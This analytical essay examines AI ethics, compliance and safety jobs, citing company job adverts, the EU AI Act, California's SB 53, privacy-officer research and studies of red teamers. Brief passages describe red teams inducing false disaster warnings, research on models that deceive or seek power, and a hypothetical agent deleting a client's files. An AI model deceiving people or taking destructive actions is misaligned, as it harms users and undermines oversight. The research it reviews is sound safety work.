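The main weakness of the defenders' reply is that it depends on insiders. Alex Engler made a related point after Google dismissed the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. In its summary of his article, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) says that outside researchers can do little except probe a system from the outside, and that companies usually dispute the findings. Ethicists inside the company are a stronger check, "if they are allowed to function". Published commitments therefore work best when someone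 inside can see whether the company is keeping them and is free to say so.

### Serving an employer and criticising it

That freedom is difficult to combine with paid employment. Burema (2025), in *The challenges of being an in-house AI ethicist*, describes the conflict from her own experience. Her essay covers one job at an academic institution, so it can't show how common the problem is in companies. But the institution had no product launch to protect, and commercial pressure would presumably make the conflict worse.

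Burema identifies three difficulties: unclear objectives, conflicts of interest, and disagreement between disciplines about what counts as knowledge. The ethicist has to be an auditor, educator, researcher and collaborator at the same time. In a review of the essay, Hankins describes the same person acting as colleague, researcher and evaluator. A collaborator needs engineers to mention problems early and informally, but an auditor may have to record them. Engineers who expect a bad report have a reason to stop talking, which leaves the ethicist with less to audit.

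The conflict also affects internal and public communication differently. An ethicist who criticises a model in a private meeting is still helping the employer, which can fix the fault before anyone outside notices. If she makes the same criticism in public, she may damage the company even if she is right. Staff who want to keep their influence therefore have a reason to criticise in private and reassure the public, which looks much the same as ethics washing to outsiders.

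In its *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reviews a paper and agrees with its argument that ethicists need bravery if their job is not to become a "marketing stunt". According to the summary, they must be ready to be the only person in the room who objects to a proposal, and may become the scapegoat if the product doesn't launch. This describes the risk realistically, but a company that depends on ethicists' bravery leaves them to bear that risk.

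Burema suggests instead that ethicists treat the job as ethnographic fieldwork, in which a researcher lives or works among the people she studies. They would build rapport, tell colleagues which role they are playing, negotiate, and keep examining their own position. The advice is practical, especially for the auditor nobody wants to talk to. But it fits a company less well, because an ethnographer usually expects to leave and publish what she saw, while an employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

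## Ethics and safety as compliance work

A compliance officer can point to a rule where an ethicist without authority would have to persuade colleagues. How much the rule helps depends on who wrote it and who has to follow it. Companies hire people to apply outside law to the company, to enforce its rules on users, and to enforce its rules on its own developers. Any of these three jobs can have "safety" or "compliance" in its title.

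Laws and internal rules about development can require a test, a safeguard or a delay before anyone outside the company uses a model. Only the staff who apply these rules can constrain development directly, since banning a user doesn't change the model.

### Three jobs under one name

The job in Anthropic's advert *AI Compliance Officer* is a clear example of applying the law. The officer, based in Dublin, turns the EU's AI Act and other AI laws into controls, which are fixed checks that the company can test and document. For example, a control might require a named person to read the test results before anyone releases a model. The officer also trains staff, prepares for inspections and presents the main risks to the board. Some of these controls belong to the "second line", a term from corporate risk management for staff who check the work of the teams that run the business.

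OpenAI's advert for a *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* seeks a lawyer to handle the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. The last two mostly concern content and conduct on online platforms, so even a job about the company's own legal duties can involve a lot of work on what users do.

Runway, which makes AI video tools, advertised for an *AI Safety & Responsibility Policy Manager* (November 2026). The manager writes content policies, turns them into instructions for a language model that moderates content, and checks how often the moderation is right. The manager also sends recommendations to product and engineering staff. Enforcing rules on users is traditionally trust and safety work, but the job title may suggest something else. Someone searching for AI safety jobs would find this one beside jobs researching whether models deceive people.

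Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out for its developers when the company's models are safe to train, release and keep in use. The *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* tracks which obligations each model triggers. Before a launch, the manager collects the required reviews from the safeguards and security teams and looks for gaps early enough to fix them.

| | AI Compliance Officer | Enforcement Analyst, nuclear harms | Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy |
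|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rules, and for whom | Lawmakers' rules for Anthropic | Anthropic's rules for users | Anthropic's rules for its developers |
| Department | Integrity & Compliance | Safeguards | Not stated |
| Who uses the output | Regulators, auditors, the board | Enforcement, policy and engineering staff | Executives, the board, launch teams |
| What counts as success | The company can prove that it obeys the law | Analysts catch misuse and leave legitimate research alone | Each model meets the policy's standard at launch |
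| Power to delay a release | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Pay | €200,000–255,000 | $245,000–285,000 | $190,000–235,000 |

Anthropic doesn't mention the power to delay a release in any of the three adverts. The programme manager attends launch meetings but has to bring in "policy owners" for decisions. When safety obligations conflict with a launch date, Anthropic wants the manager to "hold a line on process while staying pragmatic", but doesn't explain what happens if the manager can't do both. The compliance officer can bypass a reluctant product manager by taking a problem to the board, but can't veto a launch either. The rules may well stop a launch, but the people who administer them probably have to get someone else to apply them.

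Some jobs combine outside law with internal rules. The team described in Anthropic's *Audit, Security GRC* (2026) turns legal duties, customers' requirements and voluntary commitments into controls for other teams to follow. It also wants Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to check those controls continuously under human supervision. That could catch a lapse sooner than the quarterly audits, but the company would then rely on its own product to help audit the company itself.

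### The enforcement analyst adverts

In July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent dangerous uses of its models, including analysts covering nuclear weapons, chemicals and explosives, financial scams and cybercrime, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). The duties resemble those of other trust and safety jobs, though Axios described the openings as "very scary".

Anthropic's job adverts *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) have almost the same text. The analysts read real conversations with the model and judge whether a user is doing harmless research or trying to cause harm. They investigate suspected violations, document the evidence, handle urgent cases and help automate the process. Anthropic asks for a relevant degree or professional experience, plus experience in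 trust and safety, content moderation or policy enforcement on a large platform.

Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) advertises a job in Safeguards, the company's trust and safety department. Engineers use the analysts' work to correct detection systems that flag the wrong conversations, and policy staff use it to rewrite rules that have gaps. Analysts are expected to make accurate, consistent decisions, often quickly. These features put the job firmly in the compliance function, even though it requires scientific knowledge.

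The analysts' work can still lead to mitigations. If they notice that users keep getting around a safeguard in the same way, engineers can strengthen it. But this happens after launch, and the analysts depend on engineers to make the change.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems "before a model ever goes live". Neither the nuclear nor the chemical advert lists pre-launch testing as a duty. The spokesperson may have been describing the whole department, because other jobs in it involve such tests. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* runs tests before and after launch, reports unexpected changes in a model's behaviour and presses for mitigations. Its *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) writes the rules on weapons and builds tests for them.

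The safety evaluations analyst works much closer to the release decision than the nuclear analyst, but their titles are so similar that sorting the adverts by title would group them together. Not all 32 openings are for pre-launch testing, although the spokesperson's remark could give that impression. Counting them all as testing jobs would overstate how many people check a model before its public release.

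According to the spokesperson, Anthropic names the exact harm in each job title to help it find the right candidates. That is plausible, since a nuclear engineer might ignore an advert for a content moderator. The titles also attract journalists, and Axios concluded that the company was putting money behind its belief in the dangers of AI. If 32 people each earned $265,000, the middle of the nuclear analyst's pay range, their salaries would total about $8.5 million a year. That would pay for a substantial enforcement team, but it is a small sum for a frontier developer, so it can't show how Anthropic weighs safety against other spending.

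Axios also reported that Anthropic says it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety. Olson's estimate in March seemed to imply only about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Anthropic may have hired quickly over the next four months, but it may also count enforcement analysts whom Olson left out.

### Where companies put AI governance

Most companies that use AI don't train frontier models, and their compliance work differs from that of companies that do. The fullest public figures on this work come from the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* by IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance. IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024 and produced the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

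Half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. According to IAPP, the most senior person in AI governance reported to the general counsel (the company's top lawyer) in 23% of organisations, to the chief executive in 17% and to the chief information officer in 14%. The reporting line probably affects which problems get attention, because a general counsel is likely to ask first whether the company could be sued or fined, while a chief information officer is likely to ask first whether the system works.

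The teams were small. Organisations expected to need an average of 9.8 people for AI governance over the following year, and 78% gave a number from one to ten. A few very large employers pulled the average up, so the typical figure was probably well below it. IAPP describes the number as people to assign to the work in one place and as additional staff in another, so it is a poor guide to the size of existing teams.

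Only 10 of 671 organisations expected to need no AI governance professionals, but just 8% were recruiting them. The rest presumably planned to give the work to existing employees. Privacy departments had taken on additional responsibility for AI governance in 59% of cases, and many of their staff still have their old jobs to do. Of the respondents, 64% called their AI governance budget insufficient and 18% called it sufficient.

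Boston Consulting Group, one of the companies IAPP profiles, shares the work between departments. Its consultants assess a project's risks before it starts, and specialists in engineering, security, data protection and law then decide which safeguards the developers must build. A council of senior executives reviews every high-risk project. BCG supplied this account itself and describes the council as giving "review and guidance", so it is unclear whether the council can refuse a project.

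Both publishers stand to gain from findings of a shortage of staff and money, because IAPP sells training and certificates in AI governance and Credo AI sells software for it. The sample probably also overstates the role of privacy departments. Many IAPP members are privacy staff, and IAPP drew the respondents to its next survey from its members (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025, *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*).

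Among respondents whose privacy department had primary responsibility, 67% were confident of complying with the AI Act, according to IAPP. The Act was not yet in force when IAPP asked, so the figure measures confidence rather than compliance and does not show that privacy departments do this work best.

The later survey, from April to June 2025, had more than 600 respondents and covered digital governance in general. IAPP reports that 87% chose reputation as a motive for their organisations to do this work, 79% chose consumer expectations and 62% chose technological risk. Regulation was not in the top three, which is surprising for a profession so close to the law, but it may matter more than its rank implies because a fine also damages a company's reputation. In the same survey, 74% were also responsible for technological innovation or business growth. Those responsible for growth have a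 reason to find a way for a product to launch.

### What the new laws require

Two laws now create much of the compliance work at frontier developers, and Anthropic lists experience with either one as a preferred qualification for its compliance officer.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company makes available in the EU. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including with simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties generally begin when a company has used at least 10^25 calculations to train a model. A Code of Practice describes how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Signatories have had to follow the code since August 2025, and the European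 Commission enforces it from August 2026.

To meet these duties, a company needs technical staff to run the tests, security staff to guard the model, and compliance staff to record the results, send reports on time and answer the regulator. The Act also places duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and these affect far more companies. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. A bank that planned its hiring around the original date could have had trained staff in place before the duties began.

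California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents (normally within 15 days), and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Developers therefore need people to write the framework, keep evidence that the company follows it, and be ready to report incidents.

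SB 53 mainly gives legal force to the safety standards that a company writes into its framework, and it sets few of its own. If a developer commits there to running a certain test before launch, an employee who insists on the test is applying both a company rule and the law. The company can still weaken the framework, but within 30 days of a significant change it must publish the new version and explain the change. It can also leave safety policies out of the framework, and those stay voluntary.

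New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* in December 2026. But the US government wants a federal framework that would override state AI laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. If Congress agrees, staff whose authority comes from SB 53 could lose it. IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), which draws on a survey of nearly 600 governance professionals, lists a political focus on making governance a lower priority among the ten leading risks.

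### The precedent of privacy officers

Companies have already turned privacy, one ethical concern, into a compliance profession. In a 2011 article and their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reported on interviews with chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders. US privacy law looked weak as written because there was no general privacy statute, but the officers described senior positions, growing resources and a say in how their companies designed products.

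Bamberger and Mulligan traced much of privacy officers' influence to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices without listing them in advance. Since nobody could say exactly what would satisfy the commission, a checklist was not enough, and executives needed a privacy officer whose judgement they trusted. State laws also made privacy failures public and expensive by forcing companies to disclose data breaches.

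Ari Waldman, another legal scholar, reached a much bleaker conclusion after interviewing engineers as well as lawyers and privacy staff. He found that privacy leaders' commitments often didn't reach the people who designed the products. *Minimum Viable Ethics* summarizes his argument that companies limit privacy staff's contact with product teams, and that extensive paperwork and an emphasis on procedure produce weak protection. On this view, the staff's work "ends up serving corporate surveillance interests", whatever they intend.

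Both findings could be true. Bamberger and Mulligan looked at privacy officers' standing in the company, while Waldman looked at what reached the designers. A privacy officer can gain a bigger budget and a seat in executive meetings while the company's app keeps collecting the same data. Bamberger and Mulligan also chose successful officers, who had a reason to describe themselves as influential. Waldman's method could miss some influence, because an engineer may never hear about a project that the privacy officer stopped before it reached engineering. Waldman's evidence is still more relevant to whether a product changed.

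The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how work like this can satisfy the law without achieving its purpose. Her main example was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left much of what employers had to do unclear. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to one another as legal requirements. Judges came to treat these measures as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether they worked, so employers helped to decide what compliance meant.

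Edelman called such measures symbolic structures. They can be effective, and the people who run them may be sincere. Bromley and Powell describe a gap between means and ends, and Edelman adds that the ineffective practice becomes part of the legal standard. A regulator who accepts it can no longer require anything better of the company.

Parts of this process are visible in AI. According to CSIS, the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. Anthropic says its US regulatory lawyer advises the company as new laws develop and supports its dealings with regulators and standards bodies. The same person may therefore help the company obey a rule and discuss what the rule should mean. This arrangement makes sense because companies know things about their models that officials need to learn. Writing existing practice into law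 also helps because it may stop a developer from dropping an expensive test when competition gets tougher.

The work can become symbolic too. The manager in Anthropic's job advert *Compliance Governance & Oversight Lead* maintains policies, tests controls, runs training, follows up failures and reports to senior staff. Testing controls guards against policies that everyone ignores, but a control can work as intended and still have little effect on the risk. For example, if a rule requires someone to read the test results before launch, an auditor can confirm that the person read them even if the test was poor.

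Nobody has yet shown that the last step in Edelman's account has happened with AI. Good evidence would be a case in which a regulator or judge accepted a company's safety framework as proof of adequate care without checking whether the safeguards worked. American judges took decades to defer to employers' policies, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

### Leverage and its limits

A legal duty gives staff an argument to use with product teams. The research manager whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed said that people skip a review if they don't have to do it, and a law can require one. Interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* also found that pointing to regulation helped them get changes into products, though the study's title refers to how narrow the resulting ethics was.

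The narrowing could come from laws such as SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An employee can cite SB 53 if she finds that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, but not if she finds that it gives women worse medical advice than men, even though the second fault could harm more people in total. The EU's code covers more risks, but it singles out four for special attention: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

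Frontier laws may also narrow the work to set points in a model's development. Zweifel-Keegan observes that the first of these laws treat a model as an artefact that a company can package and review at such points. Compliance staff will concentrate on those reviews. A harm that emerges slowly, as thousands of businesses build on a model, is harder to cover in a review before launch.

This would matter little if companies hired extra people for the legal duties and left everyone else's work unchanged. But suppose a team of six works on fairness, privacy and misuse, and a new law takes up four people's time. If the company hires nobody, only two are left for everything the law doesn't cover. This is probably common, given that 64% of IAPP's respondents are already short of money.

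Established laws do not protect a team from cuts, either. A 2026 survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, found that the median privacy team size fell from eight people to five in a year. Different people may have answered each year, so the true fall could be smaller. Privacy has had large fines and specialist regulators for years, so AI governance staff can hardly expect their newer laws to protect them better.

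The trade-off therefore affects staff unevenly. People who work on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control gain a legal argument for work they were already doing, and lose little. Colleagues of fairness specialists at the same company may now have an official reason to give fairness work lower priority, unless another law, such as a ban on discrimination in lending, covers the product. A vaguer law could help fairness specialists by leaving more to professional judgement, as it did for the privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied, but it would also give companies more room to decide what counts as compliance.

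## Ethics and safety as technical work

A law can require a company to test a model before launch, but technical staff still have to write the test. They also build tools that monitor a system in use, and they change how it behaves. About half of the early adverts that Rismani and Moon collected were for technical jobs, and at frontier developers these jobs now pay far more than communications or compliance work. But much of the technical work only describes a system, and even a very good description may not lead to changes in the product.

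### Tests, tools and training changes

Google DeepMind's advert *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* covers most of what technical staff produce. The engineer writes evaluations, which are repeatable tests of how a model behaves, for risks such as cyberattacks. The engineer also builds mitigations. Some change the model's training, either by giving it good answers to imitate or by rewarding it for good behaviour, and others are tools outside the model, such as logging and monitoring.

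| What staff produce | What it does | Does it change the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures how often a model does something harmful | No, unless someone acts on the result |
| Safety assessment | Collects test results in a document | No, unless someone acts on it |
| Log | Records what the model did, so that staff can investigate | No |
| Monitor that can block actions | Stops or pauses a harmful action | Yes, though the model stays the same |
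| Training change | Makes the model less likely to attempt the action | Yes, it changes the model itself |

Google DeepMind counts logging as a mitigation, but a log that nobody reads protects nobody.

Suppose a law firm uses an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) to tidy its folders, and the agent deletes a client's contracts. An engineer at the developer finds the incident in the logs, builds an evaluation from it, and learns that the newest model makes the same mistake in 8% of similar cases. A colleague then trains the model to ask before it deletes anything, another adds a monitor that pauses large deletions, and the rate falls to 1%. Without the evaluation, they wouldn't have known what to fix or whether the fix worked, but the evaluation alone wouldn't have changed the product. The 1% needs checking too, because if the colleague trained the model on the same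 cases used in the evaluation, it may have learned little beyond those cases.

The timing of a test affects what a company can do with the result. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* job, advertised in January 2026, involves building tests that run while the company trains a production model, so that the results can guide the training. Staff in its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role may work on pre-deployment assessments, which document a model's most worrying properties. A bad result early in training can lead the company to change the rest of the run, but just before launch it can only make a quick fix, delay the release or describe the problem frankly in the system card.

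The evaluations engineer also measures reasoning and helpfulness, and might build tests for hundreds of abilities. This range gives the people training the model a good reason to use the results, but an applicant can't tell from the advert how much of the job concerns safety.

### A safety researcher at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* in Safety Systems, the department that also advertised for a Safety Transparency Editor. The researcher's team trains agents to make better decisions, measures whether the training works, and builds oversight tools that reduce harmful actions.

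Most users of the researcher's work are colleagues who build models. OpenAI names partners in pre-training (the first stage, when a model learns from a huge amount of data), post-training (which then shapes its behaviour), capabilities and oversight. The researcher works with them to get mitigations into large-scale training and agent systems.

Success means that agents take fewer harmful actions but still act effectively on their own. A researcher who made agents safe by having them ask permission for every step would fail. This requirement is sensible for a product people want to use, but it assumes that OpenAI should build autonomous agents.

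The fourth question is whether the researcher can delay a release. OpenAI doesn't mention any such power, say who the researcher reports to, or list a product or launch team among the partners. It has advertised a separate job, Safety Program Manager, for someone to track safety reviews and tables of risks during launches, and to bring together views from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff. The person who best understands how an agent fails may therefore influence the launch decision only through an entry in a risk table that someone else manages.

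The researcher earns $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity, nearly twice the editor's salary. Applicants need strong research or engineering skills but no earlier experience in safety, perhaps because OpenAI wants to recruit from a larger pool. Technical skills also suit a job that depends on cooperation with training teams, who will probably take a suggestion more seriously from someone who could do their work.

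OpenAI promised more in a June 2026 advert for a *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, whose findings will "directly influence" product launches. The researcher shows how a model might deceive people or seek power, turns those demonstrations into tests, and works with policy and legal staff as well as engineers. This influence is valuable, but it doesn't give the researcher the right to decide on a launch, and OpenAI doesn't explain how a finding would reach the people who do decide or whether they would have to respond to it.

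### Red teaming as organisational work

Red teaming, the deliberate search for a system's failures, is one of the few kinds of technical safety work that researchers have studied as a job. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. Eight worked at technology companies, two worked for firms that test other companies' systems, five were university researchers and two worked on government projects. Ren and colleagues recruited them through social networks and referrals. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes each.

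The testers' average age was 26, and more than half had done red teaming for less than a year. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. On another project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the "blue team", the staff who defend the system. One company also recruited particularly aggressive users to join its attacks.

The work could be unpleasant, and most companies offered no psychological support. An engineer at an e-commerce company said managers gradually moved the task of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. She was one of two women in the study, too few to show how common this is.

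Red teams usually started testing late. Eleven interviewees described testing that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage required expensive changes and perhaps a delayed launch.

One tester's team attacked a weather prediction system and got it to produce false disaster warnings. Managers first thought the warnings might make entertaining publicity. Then the team broke into the system behind the product, and the defenders couldn't repair the flaw because it lay in the basic design. The managers were furious and told the team to stop. Another tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders should win, because that would avoid trouble later.

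Companies were more receptive to other findings. When people testing an AI therapy product showed signs of distress, the company arranged for a human counsellor to follow up. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said early results fell short of the standard for Apple's App Store. This put the team under a lot of pressure, but her managers couldn't easily ignore the problem because Apple could refuse the app.

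Ren and colleagues identify three patterns behind the failures. Organisations resist findings that would require major changes. Testers who work closely with developers fall into inertia, because they tend to look for faults in places the developers already know about. And some companies settle for what the researchers call "mediocracy", fixing only the worst problems so that regulators leave them alone. The e-commerce engineer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry.

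A company can follow a testing rule carefully without achieving the rule's purpose. One outside expert tested a government chatbot against an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A company that tests every term on such a list meets the requirement, but may still miss harmful output expressed in ordinary words.

The study has limits. Seven of the 17 interviewees worked in universities or on government projects, the managers who rejected findings didn't give their side, and nobody checked what happened to the products. Lists of banned terms may matter more under Chinese regulation than elsewhere. The timing problem probably applies more widely, because in any country a design flaw is expensive to fix once launch preparations have begun.

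Frontier developers appear to know this. OpenAI has advertised for researchers to find worrying behaviour as it emerges in pre-training, well before deployment. If the job works as described, it avoids much of the cost that made managers resist the Chinese testers' findings.

### Judgement and lists of skills

Even a well-timed test depends on someone deciding what to test for. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) describes responsible AI as judgement exercised in particular situations, rather than a set of principles that staff either apply or neglect. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the two researchers interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. The interviewees came from law enforcement, business, research and organisations that support survivors.

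The choice of field was clever because nearly everyone in it wants to stop exploitation. Their disagreements about what is responsible therefore need an explanation other than profit, which is an easy one when a technology company neglects its principles.

The interviewees disagreed most sharply about privacy. One interviewee's organisation built a chatbot for people who might be victims, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly. An investigator who works with data from the dark web had also thought about privacy and cared about victims, but argued nearly the opposite, that privacy should give way when people are being exploited and that investigators should use whatever data they can.

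Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four points where a concern can get lost. Someone has to notice it, judge it important enough to act on, be able to act, and build the response into a system that lasts. An interviewee who searched public records for signs of trafficking had almost nothing to say when asked whether the method could lead to profiling by nationality. A researcher building a tool to assess forced labour wanted to spend time with the people who would use it, but their fellowship provided no money, contacts or mandate for this, and the prototype was never finished. Another interviewee had seen organisations abandon working tools when staff left.

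These results suggest that a list of skills leaves out much of what determines how someone does the job. Anthropic asks its alignment scientists for experience in software or machine learning research, welcomes experience with reinforcement learning, and wants people who care about the impact of AI. OpenAI wants "excellent judgment" from its agent safety researcher. These requests are reasonable, and nobody could do either job without the technical skills. But the chatbot designer and the investigator could both meet these requests and still build very different systems.

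The interviewees who could act on their concerns tended to have spare time and resources, either experience in more than one profession or regular contact with affected people, and a mandate that others accepted. For example, a researcher at an international organisation could refuse to share victims' data with the police because the researcher's unit was responsible for protection. A more useful job advert would therefore state whom the new employee will meet outside the company, how much time they will have for problems nobody assigned them, and what they may refuse to do.

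Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people said about their own decisions and didn't interview survivors or assess the tools, so they can't show that people with broader experience built safer systems. Work on trafficking is also very different from work on frontier AI, although a model developer has to make similar choices about which data to collect and which harms to look for.

### The share of research that concerns safety

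Published papers are another way to find out what technical staff work on. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. When they divided credit for each paper according to how many of its authors worked at each institution, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

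Strauss and colleagues list 383 safety papers from companies and 2,157 company papers under "all" generative AI. It is unclear whether the larger number includes the safety papers, but their overall total of 9,439 is correct only if it doesn't. Safety papers make up 15% of the companies' papers if the two numbers are separate, and 18% if they overlap. Both shares are higher than the universities' share.

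The companies' safety papers increasingly concerned alignment and testing before release, while research on bias declined. Only 4% of all the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% at the universities. These figures are probably too low, because they come from a keyword search. A paper counted as medical if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so the search could easily miss a study of how a model diagnoses skin cancer. But the search was the same for both groups, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference.

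A smaller analysis, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), looked for trends across 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. A language model classified all of them by their titles. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. But Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which a count of its main blog misses. An earlier study by the think tank IAPS, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined only safety papers, so it did not need to estimate their share of all research. It included 80 papers from the same three companies between January 2022 and July 2024.

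The main objection to all these counts is that publication is a poor guide to effort. Companies have good reasons to publish safety research, since it may help others and improves their reputation. They also have good reasons not to publish methods that make their models more capable. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 10 of them in safety, and each writes one paper a year. If it publishes 8 of the 10 safety papers and 12 of the other 90, safety will make up 40% of its published research but only 10% of its research effort.

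Publication counts can also understate safety work. A company might hold back an embarrassing result about its own model, and an engineer who spends a year improving a monitor may have nothing to publish. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, which report a lot of safety testing. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* acknowledges that its biggest fault is counting every publication equally, when a blog post and a research paper can represent very different amounts of work. Headcounts like Olson's come closer to measuring effort, but they depend on who counts as safety staff.

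The counts are better evidence of which problems companies discuss in public. The topics companies choose probably affect what other researchers study, because the companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities'.

### Influence over the system and over the decision to build it

Technical staff arguably have more influence than their non-technical colleagues, because a change in training reaches everyone who uses the model, while engineers can ignore a policy analyst's guideline. OpenAI's agent safety researcher works with the teams that make training changes, and Anthropic's evaluations engineer supplies results during training.

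The Chinese red teamers also had technical skills, but many couldn't get the problems they found fixed. They tested systems that other people had already built, and others decided what to fix. This suggests that influence comes much more from access to the training process and early involvement than from technical skill alone. Staff who only measure harms may have little more power than the policy analyst.

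Critics worry that technical work replaces ethical questions with questions that a test can answer. Strauss and colleagues argue that most tests cover only what researchers already know how to measure. They also think companies have begun to treat bias as part of a model's personality, when it used to mean a pattern of errors that affects some groups more than others. In the trafficking study, the dark-web investigator approached responsible AI by labelling, auditing and validating the data. Those steps make the results more reliable but don't settle whether anyone should have collected the data.

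One advert supports both the critics and their opponents. In November 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a *Researcher, Alignment* on a team that focuses on "risks that we can quantify". Yet the first duty listed concerns qualities that are subjective, depend on context and are "hard to measure". OpenAI is evidently willing to pay people to work on problems that have no ready-made test.

Measuring a problem can help a company fix it, which answers part of the criticism. "The chatbot flatters people" starts as a vague complaint, but once researchers can measure flattery, engineers can train a model to do less of it. Measurement can also give a company a reason not to release a model, for example if a test shows that it gives real help to someone making a weapon.

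Some questions would remain even with perfect measurements. A company planning a companion chatbot for lonely teenagers could measure how often the chatbot encourages them to withdraw from their friends, and train it to do so less. Someone would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable and whether the company should sell the product at all. As Moss said, when a product works exactly as intended, there may be no defect for an engineer to find.

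Technical staff can ask questions like this. In the trafficking study, the developers of a tool for screening workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline practitioners were in favour, but the team decided the risk to workers was too great and left the photographs out. They made this ethical decision as part of designing the tool. But they worked at a research institute, where one of them said they had the "luxury of time".

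None of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind adverts for technical staff lists deciding whether to build a product as a duty. The communications and compliance adverts don't either, so technical framing can't fully explain the omission. These companies hire safety staff to work on models they already intend to build. A safety researcher with access to training can greatly change how an agent behaves, but has no more formal say than a press officer in whether the company should make agents.

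## What happens when staff raise a concern

Most ethics and safety staff can't stop a launch themselves, so they have to persuade someone who can. Many people who work on software report ethical concerns. In a survey of 217 practitioners for *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 57% said that their organisation's software raised ethical concerns to some extent. Of the 181 who answered another question, 38% said that someone had asked them to work on software they considered unethical. In a 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Both surveys cover software in general, and these figures don't show how many products changed as a result of such concerns.

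Before a concern can change a product, staff usually have to learn that the product exists, measure the harm, propose a way to reduce it, negotiate with the product team and get a decision.

### The people researchers interviewed and watched

Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer give the most detailed account of these steps in *Minimum Viable Ethics*. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies in the US. Half were at social media companies and half at companies that mainly serve other businesses. Eighteen worked for firms with at least 80,000 employees. Most were engineers or product and project managers, and five were contractors or volunteers. The researchers left out legal and policy staff to hear from the people closest to the products. This limits the study, because lawyers turned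 out to be some of the interviewees' most powerful allies.

Ali and three colleagues, one of whom worked at Google, interviewed 25 people. Four of the interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, and they gave the researchers some idea of how coworkers see ethics staff.

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) watched people at work inside a company, which neither of the other teams did. They partnered with a technology organisation that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible AI (RAI) procedures. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on three governance team meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist, about 22 hours in all. They also held five interviews and two informal conversations. They weren't allowed to record, and they could have missed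 discussions outside the meetings.

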